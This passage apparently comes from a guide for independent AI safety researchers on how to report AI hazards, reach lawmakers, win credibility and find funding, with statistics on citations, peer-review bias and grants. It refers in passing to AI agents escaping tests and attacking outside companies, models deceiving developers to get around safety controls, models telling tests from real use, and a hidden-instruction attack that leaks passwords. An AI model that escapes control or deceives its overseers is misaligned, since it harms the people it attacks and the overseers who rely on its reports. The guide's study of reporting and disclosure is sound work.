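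Papers with a single citation can't have been cited by both sides, so a fairer comparison leaves them out. Among papers with at least two citations, both parties' committees had cited 31.1%, compared with an expected 58.7%. For think tanks, the overlap was 20.5%, compared with an expected 50.6%. The gap remained when the two sides wrote about the same issue. For example, a left-leaning and a right-leaning think tank each published a document on the minimum wage, and only one of the 62 papers they cited between them appeared in both.

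Committees under Democratic control were also nearly 1.8 times as likely as those under Republican control to cite any science in a document. In a survey of about 3,500 people who work in and around government, 96% of Democrats but only 63.7% of Republicans at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge. Furnas and colleagues point out that citing less science doesn't necessarily mean using less evidence, because legislators also hear from industry, regulators and the press. Their data cover all subjects and end in 2021, so the pattern may be different for AI.

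So Ruth's study of 40 past incidents may persuade one office and have little effect in another. A Republican aide who distrusts academics might listen to a bank's security chief who wants to know when an AI agent has escaped. She should change only which evidence comes first. The facts and the request should stay the same in every office, because staff talk to each other. Proposals on this subject can win support from both parties. Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require companies to have their most advanced models evaluated before release.

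Preprints may also carry less weight in Congress than at the agencies. They made up under 2% of the papers cited by only one party's committees, whereas Tran and colleagues found that comments on AI sent to agencies cited preprints nearly as often as peer-reviewed articles. Much of that difference is probably because the comments were about AI, a field whose researchers post more preprints than most scientists do.

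### Committees from January 2027

The November 2026 elections filled every seat in the House and about a third of the Senate, and the new Congress begins in January 2027. In each chamber, the majority party chairs the committees, decides which hearings to hold and controls most committee staff jobs. If the majority changes, the aide who answered a researcher's email in the autumn may have moved to the minority staff or left. Retirements and new assignments will change who sits on the committees that deal with AI even if the majority stays the same.

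A change in party control can affect how much research a committee uses. Furnas and colleagues found that committees switching from Republican to Democratic control cited science 196 more times, on average, in the following two-year Congress.

Bills lapse if they haven't become law when the old Congress ends, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. Ruth should use December to finish her one-page summary and draft text, then check the new committee lists before deciding whom to contact. She could start with members who sponsored AI bills in the last Congress and are still in office. They have to decide whether to change the text before they reintroduce it, and a reporting clause is easier to add then than after the bill has cosponsors.

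## Where does evidence of an actual AI hazard go?

A researcher who finds that a deployed AI system is dangerous should privately tell whoever can fix it, usually the company that runs the product. If the researcher instead publishes a prompt that makes a pharmacy's chatbot leak prescriptions, anyone can use it until the pharmacy fixes the fault. The researcher should report the hazard promptly, even if the report is rough, whereas a proposal can wait for reviewers and often benefits from public criticism.

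### What a useful report contains

Tomas has to give the company's engineers enough information to reproduce the fault and decide how urgent it is, but he doesn't have to explain why it occurs.

- The system and version: the product, its web address or app version, the underlying model if he knows it, and the date and time of each test. Companies often change models without announcing it.
- The conditions: the type of account, the settings, and the steps that led to the fault.
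- The evidence: logs or screenshots with personal details blacked out, and the number of attempts that succeeded and failed.
- The severity: who could be harmed, how badly, and how much skill an attacker would need.
- Who else has been told, when, and whether he plans to publish.

The count of failed attempts is easy to forget. According to Campus Technology's *U.S. AI Task Force Discusses Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026), OpenAI cautions that its published reports of misbehaviour don't show how often its models misbehave. Marta avoids that problem because she counted the failed attempts too.

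Tomas should stop testing once he is sure the fault is real, because collecting 200 prescriptions would prove little more than collecting two and would make him look like a thief. If a model gave out dangerous information about weapons, the first message should describe only the type of problem and ask for a secure way to send the details.

### Who accepts reports from outsiders?

| Recipient | Who may report | What the recipient must do | Does the reporter hear back? | Use so far |
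|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own programme | Usually anyone, though some programmes are by invitation | Whatever its policy promises, plus any duties under privacy or security law | Usually an acknowledgement | Each company decides what to disclose |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Nothing by law; editors choose what to publish | The reporter can check whether the entry appears | More than 1,000 incidents |
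| California's Office of Emergency Services | Anyone who knows of a "critical safety incident" | It may review a report from the public but doesn't have to | No right to a reply | First annual report due in 2027 |
| EU AI Office's whistleblower tool | People who learn of a breach through work connected with a model provider | Protect the reporter's identity and follow up | Yes, through a secure inbox | Open since November 2025; number of reports unknown |
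| National regulators under the EU AI Act | Anyone with grounds to think somebody has broken the Act | Take the complaint into account | Depends on the country | No EU-wide total |

The company's programme is normally the place to start, but it may cover less than its name suggests. Many programmes began as ways to report software flaws, and they handle a model's bad answers separately. Google's reward programme for AI flaws, launched in October 2025, pays people who show that Google's products can leak data or take unauthorised actions, but it directs complaints about harmful text to the feedback button inside the product. Marta should therefore describe her result to a company as password theft, which security staff know how to handle, rather than as a model following the wrong instructions.

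A pharmacy chain may have no such programme, but Tomas can look for a security contact on its website or write to its privacy officer. He should tell the chain even if he suspects the model is at fault, because the cause may be the database permissions the chain gave the chatbot. If the chain ignores him, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can pass technical reports to companies, and normally publishes them after 45 days. The US health department's Office for Civil Rights accepts complaints from anybody about leaked medical records.

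A public incident database is useful for keeping a lasting record of a fault once the company has fixed it, but it is the wrong place to report one that people can still exploit. Ruth could use the AI Incident Database to find cases for her study of how quickly companies disclose failures. But its editors rely heavily on news coverage, so an increase in entries may partly reflect more reporting by journalists.

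### California's mechanism for the public

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, required the state's Office of Emergency Services to let members of the public report serious AI incidents, as the text in LegiScan's *Bill Text* sets out. The office now has a portal for confidential reports, which it links from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. According to the section of the law published by Counsel Stack, a report must include four things:

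- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short, plain description
- whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model

An outsider will often be unable to answer the last one.

Few outsiders will have evidence of an incident that California's law covers. The law covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or loss of control over a model, if death or injury results. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk" and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) summarises catastrophic risks as those involving 50 or more deaths, chemical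 or biological weapons, or more than $1 billion in theft or damage.

Tomas's leaked prescriptions and Marta's leaked passwords fall well short of the legal threshold. Owen's work on detecting when models distinguish tests from real use comes closest because it concerns deception. But under the law, deception doesn't count if it appears only in an evaluation designed to bring it out, and it must also materially increase catastrophic risk.

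Developers have much stricter duties than the state does. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers can be fined up to $1 million for a violation. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review the public's. Its annual reports will combine incidents and remove identifying details, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025), so people who report an incident may not be able to tell what happened to their report. Nobody outside the office can judge how much the public has used the portal until the first annual report appears.

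California may lower its reporting threshold. In September 2026, after AI agents had escaped from tests and attacked outside companies, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters. The recommendations, published on 18 November, include wider incident reporting and a power for the state to order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These are proposals for changing the law, and they focus on what companies must do. Ruth could suggest adding a duty to answer reports from the public. She could write to experts who advised on the recommendations, such as Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford.

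### Reporting to the EU AI Office

The AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but it gives independent researchers no equivalent way to start a case. The whistleblower tool is for people with a work connection to a model provider, and only businesses that build on a provider's model have a specific right to complain to the AI Office about that provider.

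Owen can still write to the AI Office, although it doesn't have to answer him. He may have more success interesting a member of its scientific panel, which can send the office a qualified alert.

If the pharmacy chain operated in the EU, Tomas could complain to the national authority that enforces the AI Act, but he would probably get a faster result through privacy law. A company that learns of a personal data breach normally has 72 hours to report it to the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A clear email from Tomas could start the 72-hour period.

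### Why whistleblower laws leave outsiders out

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people from retaliation by their employers. A company might fire an engineer who reports a danger, or sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement. The law can require the company to rehire her or pay her lost wages. Many laws also protect contractors, because a company can retaliate by ending their contracts.

SB 53 follows this pattern. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it protects employees of frontier developers who report certain risks or violations. In the final law, the main protections go to employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety risks. The EU's rules also cover freelancers, volunteers and job applicants, but everyone covered must have learned of the problem through work.

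A company can close an outside researcher's account, sue for breach of its terms of service or claim that the testing was unlawful access to a computer. An order to reinstate a fired employee wouldn't help with any of these. Marta might have counted as a contractor if the assistant's developer had paid her to test it, but she ran the experiment on her own.

### Standard flaw reports and legal safe harbour

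Software security has already dealt with much of this problem, and many AI researchers want developers to copy its solutions. They propose a standard flaw report that every developer would accept, with fields similar to the items in Tomas's email. A shared coordination centre would pass each report to all the affected companies, since a weakness in one model often exists in others. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop also recommended common formats for documenting and reporting incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

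The other proposal is a safe harbour, a company's public promise not to punish people who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules. The legal part is a promise not to sue. The technical part, which covers account suspensions, matters just as much to people who test models every day. Researchers have to send dangerous requests to check whether a model refuses them, and automatic systems may ban their accounts before anyone asks why they sent them.

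Developers worry that criminals will claim to be researchers once they are caught. Supporters of safe harbour answer that it can be limited to researchers who avoid harm, take no more private data than they need and promptly report what they find, so it wouldn't protect someone who sold stolen prescriptions. This is a good answer to the legal worry, but a company still can't easily tell in real time whether a suspicious request comes from a researcher. Registering researchers in advance would help, provided that people without a university affiliation could register too.

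Companies also reasonably fear a flood of worthless reports. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a free program that much of the internet relies on, stopped paying for bug reports after AI-written ones overwhelmed them. A standard form makes reports quicker to sort, but an LLM can fill one in too. Requiring evidence that staff can reproduce would probably filter out more of the worthless ones.

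Publication is harder to settle. Developers want time to stop an attack before a report makes the technique public, but researchers don't want a company to bury a finding by saying it is still working on a fix. Software researchers commonly agree on a publication deadline, often 90 days. However, changing how a model behaves may take longer than correcting a line of code, and some weaknesses have no complete fix. In those cases, researchers can publish the type of failure and how often it happened, but leave out the method.

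Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for many companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026 that its clients can adopt. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models goes further for a smaller group. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who receive access to their models under the code and follow certain conditions. These companies normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Neither protects Tomas if the pharmacy chain hasn't joined it.

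OpenAI uses its misalignment reporting framework, published on 16 September 2026, to disclose cases of unauthorised action and failures that challenge its safety claims, even when they caused no harm, as Campus Technology reports. This gives outsiders more evidence to study, although OpenAI decides what qualifies.

Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it is less clear how it applies to tests for problems such as dangerous advice. A researcher should save a copy of the company's policy before starting and use only their own accounts and data.

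### The government's practices for control incidents

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test powerful agents. The agencies define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that it wasn't instructed to take and that break the operator's limits. A "near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

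National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes what the agencies recommend at each stage.

1. Prepare by giving agents only the access they need, running drills and setting up "inbound reporting channels".
2. Detect problems by monitoring the agent, its software and the network, and by testing the monitors themselves.
3. Respond by preserving evidence and shutting down the affected agents.
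4. Recover by proving that the repaired controls would have caught the incident before restarting.
5. Report to the people whose systems were affected and to the government, then publicly where appropriate.

The second government report is voluntary. After meeting any legal duties, the organisation is supposed to tell NIST's AI center and the NSA about unsanctioned actions and near-misses, and explain why they happened.

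Outsiders have only a small role in this system. An inbound channel could let a researcher warn a developer that its agent has turned up somewhere it shouldn't be, but the recommendation is not binding, and the voluntary reports to government are for the organisations running the agents. Marta's finding wouldn't count as a control incident, because the agencies treat an agent that obeys an attacker's hidden instructions as having been instructed.

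A co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's practices neglect the organisations that agents break into. He counts roughly 30 incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. OpenAI told Australia about one breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm another. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so a victim may learn of a break-in when the evidence is nearly or already gone. His company sells security services, so it has an interest in the problem, but the delays are a strong reason to let outsiders raise the alarm. Anyone who finds traces of an agent on their own system should save the logs before contacting the developer.

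### The Super Intelligence Force's plans

The Super Intelligence Force is also focusing on reports from companies. In October, its leaders warned AI companies that they wouldn't tolerate "delayed notification", according to Stan. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, they called reporting a national security duty, not a voluntary step, but named no penalty or way to check compliance. The Force's head, Jay Clayton, said on 17 October that it was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, 2026). He gave the example of Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests.

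By 30 November the Force had announced no new mandate. Campus Technology reports that the Force met on 12 November and discussed national reporting standards and ways for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, to disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. Independent researchers want the same kind of protection, but the published accounts of the Force's work describe no channel for their reports.

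Ruth could add a sentence to her 72-hour proposal asking that the agency that receives companies' reports also accept them from the public, and that companies not punish people who report in good faith. Her deadline has a precedent in a Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The sponsor's staff already have to think about who must report and how quickly, so they are good people to ask about reports from the public.

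## What obstacles come from working alone, and which can be reduced?

A requirement screens for quality if it stops bad work more often than good work, whoever did it, and for status if the same work does better under a more impressive name. A reviewer who asks Owen to try his detection method on a model he has never used is screening for quality, and should ask the same of a professor. A rule that applicants must have a university email address screens for status. Many requirements do both. A funder may ask for evidence of past work as some sign that the applicant can finish a project, but people who have had a salary and colleagues can supply that evidence more easily.

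The best way to separate the two is to show readers the same work under different names and see whether their verdicts change.

### The same paper under different names

In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly split the reviewers at a computer science conference on web search into two groups. One group could see authors' names and affiliations (single-blind review) and the other couldn't (double-blind review). Nearly all of the 500 papers got two reviews from each group.

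Reviewers who saw the names were more likely to favour papers from well-known sources, even after allowing for the blind reviewers' opinions of the same papers. The odds of a favourable review were 1.63 times as high for a famous author, 1.58 times for a top-50 university and 2.10 times for one of four big technology companies. If a paper had a 25% chance of a favourable review, a top-50 university's name would raise that to about 35%, and the name of one of the four companies would raise it to about 41%.

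The comparison isn't perfect, because reviewers first say which papers they would like to review. Reviewers who saw the authors' names asked for 22% fewer papers and leaned towards papers from top institutions, so some may have been assigned a paper because they admired the author's earlier work.

Tomkins and colleagues also compared papers by academics with all the others and found no real difference. Marta could still face a penalty for having no affiliation, because "all the others" put unaffiliated authors together with those from companies, government bodies and nonprofits, and such a mixed group could easily hide the penalty.

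*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an author's fame affects peer review. It used a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher. A journal editor sent 3,299 invitations to review the paper and received 534 reports. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author, and the manuscript then named Smith, Inoua or neither.

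| Name on the manuscript | Reviewers who recommended rejection | Reviewers who recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |

The paper did about 17 percentage points worse under Inoua's unknown name than under anonymous review, and about 26 points better under Smith's famous one. But when the invitation named Inoua, the reviewers who accepted were less harsh, and his disadvantage was no longer statistically significant, while Smith's advantage remained.

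The experiment used one paper at one journal, and Smith and Inoua also helped write the study. Both worked at Chapman University, so the experiment can't show what happens to an author with no university. Such effects also vary a lot between settings. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* describes an experiment in which 899 public health professors rated four abstracts. Changing the authors' affiliation from a poor country to a rich one made the professors more likely to recommend one abstract to a colleague, but the results for the other three were inconclusive.

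The most famous demonstration is older and weaker. In 1982 Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published psychology articles to the same journals under false names from invented, low-status institutions. Editors and reviewers recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often for serious flaws in method. But Peters and Ceci didn't also resubmit the articles under their original names for comparison. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) cites experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, which found that about half of accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again, so several of the eight would probably have been rejected even under their real authors' names.

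A famous author's name helps a paper a great deal, and an unknown name probably hurts it somewhat. None of these experiments measured how the label "independent researcher" affects a paper's reception.

### Does anonymous review help?

Anonymous review seems to help researchers without a prestigious affiliation when the anonymity holds. The ICLR conference hides authors' names from reviewers but lets authors post a preprint, which anyone can look up, before the decision. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) examined 10,416 submissions from 2019 to 2025 whose scores were so close to the cutoff that a senior reviewer had to decide. At equal scores, papers without an author from a top-25 computer science institution were accepted 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often. The gap was 3.4 points where a preprint had made the authors identifiable and 0.2 points where none had.

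Authors who post early may differ from those who don't, so the preprint may not be the whole cause. The comparison also puts Owen in the same group as a professor at the 26th-ranked university. He can choose venues that hide authors' names and, if his paper isn't urgent, wait for the decision before posting it. If he needs to meet a government deadline or establish a date, he should post it early, because losing 3.4 points on a borderline paper is a small disadvantage.

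An author's name may matter less once a reader has formed an opinion. *The role of author identities in peer review* (Shah, 2023) examines a theoretical computer science conference that revealed authors' identities after reviewers had submitted their first reviews. Reviewers changed their overall score in 7.1% of reviews, and the changes were almost unrelated to the rank of the authors' institutions.

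### Is affiliation a reasonable shortcut?

Officials judge research partly by its source. In Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, the political scientist Carey Doberstein describes giving policy staff in the British Columbia government excerpts from research on the minimum wage and income splitting, with the authors switched for half the readers. The odds of a higher credibility rating nearly quadrupled when he credited an excerpt from the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank, to University of Toronto academics, and fell by 68% when he credited a Toronto paper to a left-leaning think tank. He reports the same pattern in three other provinces.

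He didn't test unaffiliated authors, and a think tank without a clear political leaning might do better. But if Ruth wants civil servants to believe her study of 40 incidents, a co-author at a university may help her more than a think tank's logo.

Busy readers have a defensible reason to judge work by who wrote it. In the early 2000s, the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose members write technical standards for the internet, received about 80 manuscripts a week, averaging 23 pages each. Nobody could read 1,800 pages a week, so people looked at who had written them. Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, found a natural experiment in the emails announcing these manuscripts. When staff were overloaded, they replaced some authors' names with "et al.", for reasons unrelated to the authors' ability.

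Hiding an author's name reduced a proposal's chance of publication more when the author chaired a working group, a post roughly like a journal editor's. Simcoe and Waguespack estimated that names explained up to two-thirds of the gap in publication between high- and low-status authors. In the published version, *Status, Quality, and Attention*, the figure is three-quarters.

Simcoe and Waguespack then tested whether the preference was unfair. If chairs got weaker proposals accepted, other people should have cited those proposals less after publication. They found little sign of that and tentatively concluded that an author's name is informative about quality. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a similar test at ICLR, where they could also follow the rejected papers, and found no evidence that authors outside the top institutions had to meet a higher standard.

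Attention improves work, which weakens this defence. Proposals with a visible high-status name drew more discussion and went through more revisions, so some of their later success may have come from the help the name attracted. Judging work by affiliation can also be right on average and wrong about Marta. An aide can reasonably use affiliation to decide what to read first, but affiliation is a poor reason to dismiss something the aide has already read.

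One way an outsider can respond to the shortcut is to answer a request. The effect of authors' names disappeared for proposals that a working group had effectively commissioned, perhaps because people were going to read those carefully whoever wrote them. Ruth may get a similar benefit if a committee clerk or an aide has asked for her figures.

The other is to find a co-author with standing. The *Nobel and novice* experiment is direct evidence that this works, since Inoua and Smith wrote the paper together and it did far better when reviewers saw Smith's name. The drawback is that those reviewers didn't know Inoua had written any of it. The co-author must do real work on the paper, because most journals treat adding a name for show as misconduct.

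### Short grants and small funders

AI safety has plenty of money for a small field, but most of it goes out in amounts too large for one person. Readers can estimate the average grant from *AI safety funder bulletin*, a rough tally from mid-2026.

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Grants | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 226 | $1.8 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 89 | $390,000 |
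| Manifund | $6 million | 234 | $26,000 |

Most major funders have a minimum grant size, according to *A qualitative case for LTFF*. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which specialised in grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, is closing. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017 for just under $35 million, an average of roughly $42,000 each, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*.

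The replacement fund takes applications from individuals and aims to answer quickly, but the launch announcement mentions only about $1 million in seed money. Unless the new team raises more, that would pay for about 24 grants of the old average size. The outgoing managers are fairly relaxed about the change and point out in *Closing the LTFF* that other funders now make many grants in the same areas. One is BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making fast grants to individuals in 2026 and plans to give about $4 million this year. Another is Manifund, which lets individual "regrantors" make their own funding decisions and lists recent grants ranging from $5,000 to $100,000.

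Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) accepted 37.4% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023, with a median response time of 29 days. But one applicant wrote in a comment on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* that they had emailed twice in four months without a reply. The fund had put on hold about 40% of the grants it considered good enough to fund because it was unsure of its own income.

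A researcher on a one-year grant should start applying for the next one about six months before the money runs out, and apply to several funders at once. A stipend also has to cover things an employer would normally pay for, such as a pension and, in the United States, health insurance.

### Computing and access to models

Transformer reports that training a frontier model takes more than 100,000 specialised chips. No independent researcher will do that, but few experiments on AI risk require it. If each of Marta's 500 emails used 3,000 tokens (the word fragments that companies charge for) and the model cost $10 per million tokens, her whole experiment would cost $15.

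Owen's work costs more if he wants to look inside a model rather than just read its answers. He then needs an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and rented hardware to run it. Grants can cover this. Longterm Wiki, a database compiled by software, lists an LTFF grant that gave one independent researcher $35,000 for living expenses and $10,000 for computing.

OpenAI and Anthropic have run researcher access programmes that give outsiders free credit to use their models. The credit pays for ordinary use and usually doesn't include access to a model's internals or unreleased versions. The terms change, so applicants should check that the programme accepts people without an institution and allows tests that the model's safety filters might block. Publicly funded computing is often harder to get, because the schemes tend to require a host institution. There is little published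 evidence on whether any of these programmes leads to better research.

For closed models, Owen's best option may be a collaborator inside a company who can run his code and send back the results. A job there might not solve the problem. Transformer found that access varies within companies, and that some employees say they have little more access than academics do.

### Contracts, insurance and clearance

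Government departments usually expect the outside researchers they hire to have a registered business, proper accounts and insurance against professional mistakes. A sole trader can arrange all of this, but a $1,000 insurance policy takes a fifth of a $5,000 contract. In the United States, the tax authorities must approve a private foundation's procedures before it can make many kinds of grant to individuals, so some foundations prefer to pay only organisations.

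Fiscal sponsorship gets around much of this. A nonprofit signs the grant agreement, takes legal responsibility for the money, pays the researcher and files the reports. It keeps a fee, often between 5% and 15% of the grant. The researcher should ask whether the sponsor's insurance covers the work and who will own the results. Sponsorship can make a researcher eligible for funding that goes only to organisations, as in some of UK AISI's schemes, but it doesn't make officials more likely to believe the research. No study seems to have measured how much it helps.

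A researcher can do much less about security clearance. In the United States, an agency or approved contractor has to sponsor a person for work that needs a clearance, and the person normally has to be a citizen. Britain also requires a sponsor and usually several years' residence. These rules screen for nationality and trustworthiness, not for whether someone's research is right.

Researchers without a security clearance can stay with unclassified work. DARPA often lets foreign researchers join its fundamental research projects. Owen can also give his method to someone who has a clearance, though he may never hear how it performed on a classified system.

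### Unpaid time and distance

Writing comments, briefing aides and preparing evidence might take Ruth 20 working days a year. A university would probably count some of that work as part of a lecturer's job, but Ruth would lose a month's income. She can budget for the time in her grant application as "communicating results", leaving out lobbying if the funder forbids it.

Distance is a smaller problem than it used to be. Transformer describes the field as concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. British ministers also work in London, but an American who moves to Berkeley to be near other researchers will be far from Washington. Most people live near neither, but they live near an office of their own representative. In the 2013 experiment with House offices, more than half agreed to meet local constituents. A researcher can hold most other meetings by video and save up for one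 trip, with a week of appointments arranged beforehand.

### What a military or think-tank career costs

A career in the armed forces or at a think tank would solve many of these problems. The employer pays a salary, handles contracts and has regular contact with officials. A defence job can also provide a security clearance and access to data that outsiders won't see.

In return, the employer chooses much of the work. A new military officer usually commits to several years of service, goes where the military needs people and may never work on AI. Civilian jobs in defence research don't require that commitment and suit most researchers better, but managers still assign the projects. Think-tank staff have more say over their projects, within what funders will support.

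Employers differ more in how much they restrict publishing. US defence staff must submit work for security review before publishing it if it draws on their official duties, and this requirement can last for life for people who have had access to the most sensitive intelligence. Think tanks exist to publish, so they mainly control the wording and timing of what their staff write.

Review can also affect which projects people start. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff there scrutinised papers and mostly commented on how they would look. He said researchers who expected a refusal wondered why they should begin. An AI company has different motives from a defence ministry, but any author who has to ask permission may think this way.

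People also get less credit for their writing inside government. A memo often goes to a minister or general under a senior official's name, whereas a think tank normally prints the author's name.

Five years is far too long to commit for Ruth's single proposal. She could get most of the benefit from a fellowship or from writing one paper with a think tank. A career makes more sense for someone who wants to spend a decade on military AI, where much of the evidence is secret and an outsider will always be guessing.

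### Proving a danger without spreading it

An unknown researcher who reports a serious flaw may have to prove it, and the most convincing proof is often a working attack. If Marta publishes her hidden instructions, others can confirm the flaw, but thieves can use them too. If she withholds them, a sceptical official may suspect that she has found nothing. A professor has the same problem, but more people will believe a professor without seeing the attack.

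An independent researcher who has found an attack can ask a respected organization, such as a university security group or a government institute, to rerun it privately. If the organization confirms the result and agrees to be named, she can leave the method out of what she publishes. Software security specialists often work this way.

She can also prove that she had the details without revealing them. A hash function is a program that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma in the file changes the string, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the string. Marta publishes the string now and the file once the company has fixed the flaw. Anyone can then run the function on the file and check that it produces the same string. This shows that she had the file by the time she published the string, but not that her experiment was sound.

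Marta shouldn't decide alone whether to publish. Suppose ten people separately discover the same dangerous method, and publishing it would do more harm than good. If each has a 10% chance of misjudging this and publishing, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 65%. Marta should consult two or three people who understand the risk and, if they disagree, follow the most cautious. If a method could help someone build a weapon, even confirming that it works can help an attacker, so she should let the institute that checks it decide what to make public.

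### Sharing an idea before the credit is secure

Owen has to show his method to people who could take it. Copyright protects the wording of his paper but not the idea in it. Asking an official to sign a confidentiality agreement will usually end the conversation, and a document he sends to an agency may become public under freedom of information law.

Researchers usually protect their claim to an idea by posting a dated public version. If Owen can't find an arXiv endorser, he can put the paper on Zenodo, a free repository that gives each upload a date and a permanent identifier. If he isn't ready to publish, he can post a hash of the draft. Either would help him show that he had the idea first.

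A date doesn't ensure that people will credit Owen. Simcoe and Waguespack found that members of the internet standards body cited high-status authors more than others, while outside academics and patent applicants cited both groups equally. The members may have found the high-status authors' work more useful, or they may have cited names they knew. If Owen works with a well-known co-author, they should agree in writing whose name comes first on the paper and who presents it, so that he gets some of the attention.

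Policymakers don't credit sources the way researchers do. An aide who copies Ruth's sentence into a bill won't add a footnote, and a legislator may want to present the idea as their own. That helps the rule but leaves her with nothing to show the next funder. She should post the proposal under her name before the first meeting, keep the emails, and afterwards ask the office for a two-line letter saying that she advised it. Some offices will refuse. She should share the text anyway, because if she withholds the 72-hour rule until credit is certain, she may miss the bill she wrote it for.

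## How often do ideas from outsiders get used?

Nobody counts how many AI policy proposals come from outsiders or what happens to them. But governments have occasionally asked the public for technical ideas and recorded the results. In the two cases with the most complete counts, officials used fewer than one idea in 1,000.

### The Naval Consulting Board, 1915–18

In July 1915, the US Navy secretary asked Thomas Edison to head a board of civilian inventors and engineers. The public sent the board and the Navy Department about 110,000 ideas, according to *Naval Consulting Board of the United States* by Scott (1920), the board's official historian. The board screened the ideas in stages.

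1. Junior examiners read each letter and passed on anything with the slightest merit.
2. Senior examiners picked out the ideas that deserved an expert opinion.
3. The board's committee on the subject, such as submarines, studied each of these and reported on it.
4. If a test needed money, the full board voted on it and the Navy secretary had to approve.
5. A board member usually ran the experiment. If it worked, the board handed the device to the Navy bureau that might use it.

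About 110 ideas, or one in 1,000, reached a committee. Only one went into production, though the board developed several others that the Navy might have used later. The National Park Service (2018) identifies the one that was produced as the Ruggles Orientator, a mock pilot's seat mounted on gimbals. The Park Service says the board received about 11,000 ideas in total, but that is probably a mistake, because the board's staff indexed some 30,000 of them by subject.

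Scott also describes what was wrong with the rest, based on a sample. About three-quarters came from people who had tried to solve a technical problem without experiments and with only some of the facts. Another 16% were old or no better than what the Navy had, and 7% were impractical. Hundreds of people proposed hanging nets or plates around ships to stop torpedoes, but most didn't know how much these would slow a ship down. Many people wrote in with a goal everybody already shared but didn't explain how to reach it.

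Most inventors who had done experiments were turned away too. About 13.6% of the inventors seemed to have done some, which would be roughly 15,000 of the 110,000. Even if every idea that reached a committee came from this group, more than 99% of its members were turned away before that stage.

The US Army found 25 ideas of value among 25,000, and France seems to have done much better. From November 1915 to the armistice, French officials sent 781 of 35,313 proposals (2.2%) to technical bureaus as ready for immediate use, though Scott doesn't report how many the bureaus adopted. He thought the French proposals were better because France had long kept a large army and its own weapons factories. France also had good facilities for testing ideas, while the American board had no laboratory of its own.

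### The National Inventors Council, from 1940

The US government tried again in August 1940, before it entered the Second World War, with a new council that examined 29,300 inventions in roughly its first year, according to TIME's *Crackpot Holiday*. They included a bomb filled with skunk musk and a harness that would let trained seals tow torpedoes. The Army and Navy accepted some of the others, but TIME doesn't report how many were tested or used.

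Historians will struggle to work out how often ideas sent to the National Inventors Council were used. A law professor who looked for the council's files in 2003 found that they were still classified, that two boxes of drawings were missing, and that most of the incoming letters had been destroyed. In *The Mystery of the Classified and Missing National Inventors Council (NIC) Files*, Cavicchi does credit the council with a few successes, such as a long-lasting battery for walkie-talkies and a signalling mirror for pilots who had been shot down.

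The council's rules for submissions dealt with the faults Scott had described. Stearns (1941), in *Inventors being search for a secret weapon*, explained that the council refused ideas that gave only an objective. For example, a proposal for a bomb that follows an aeroplane until it hits was no use unless the sender could say how it would work. The council also advised people with an idea outside their own field to discuss it first with an expert they trusted.

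### The Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010

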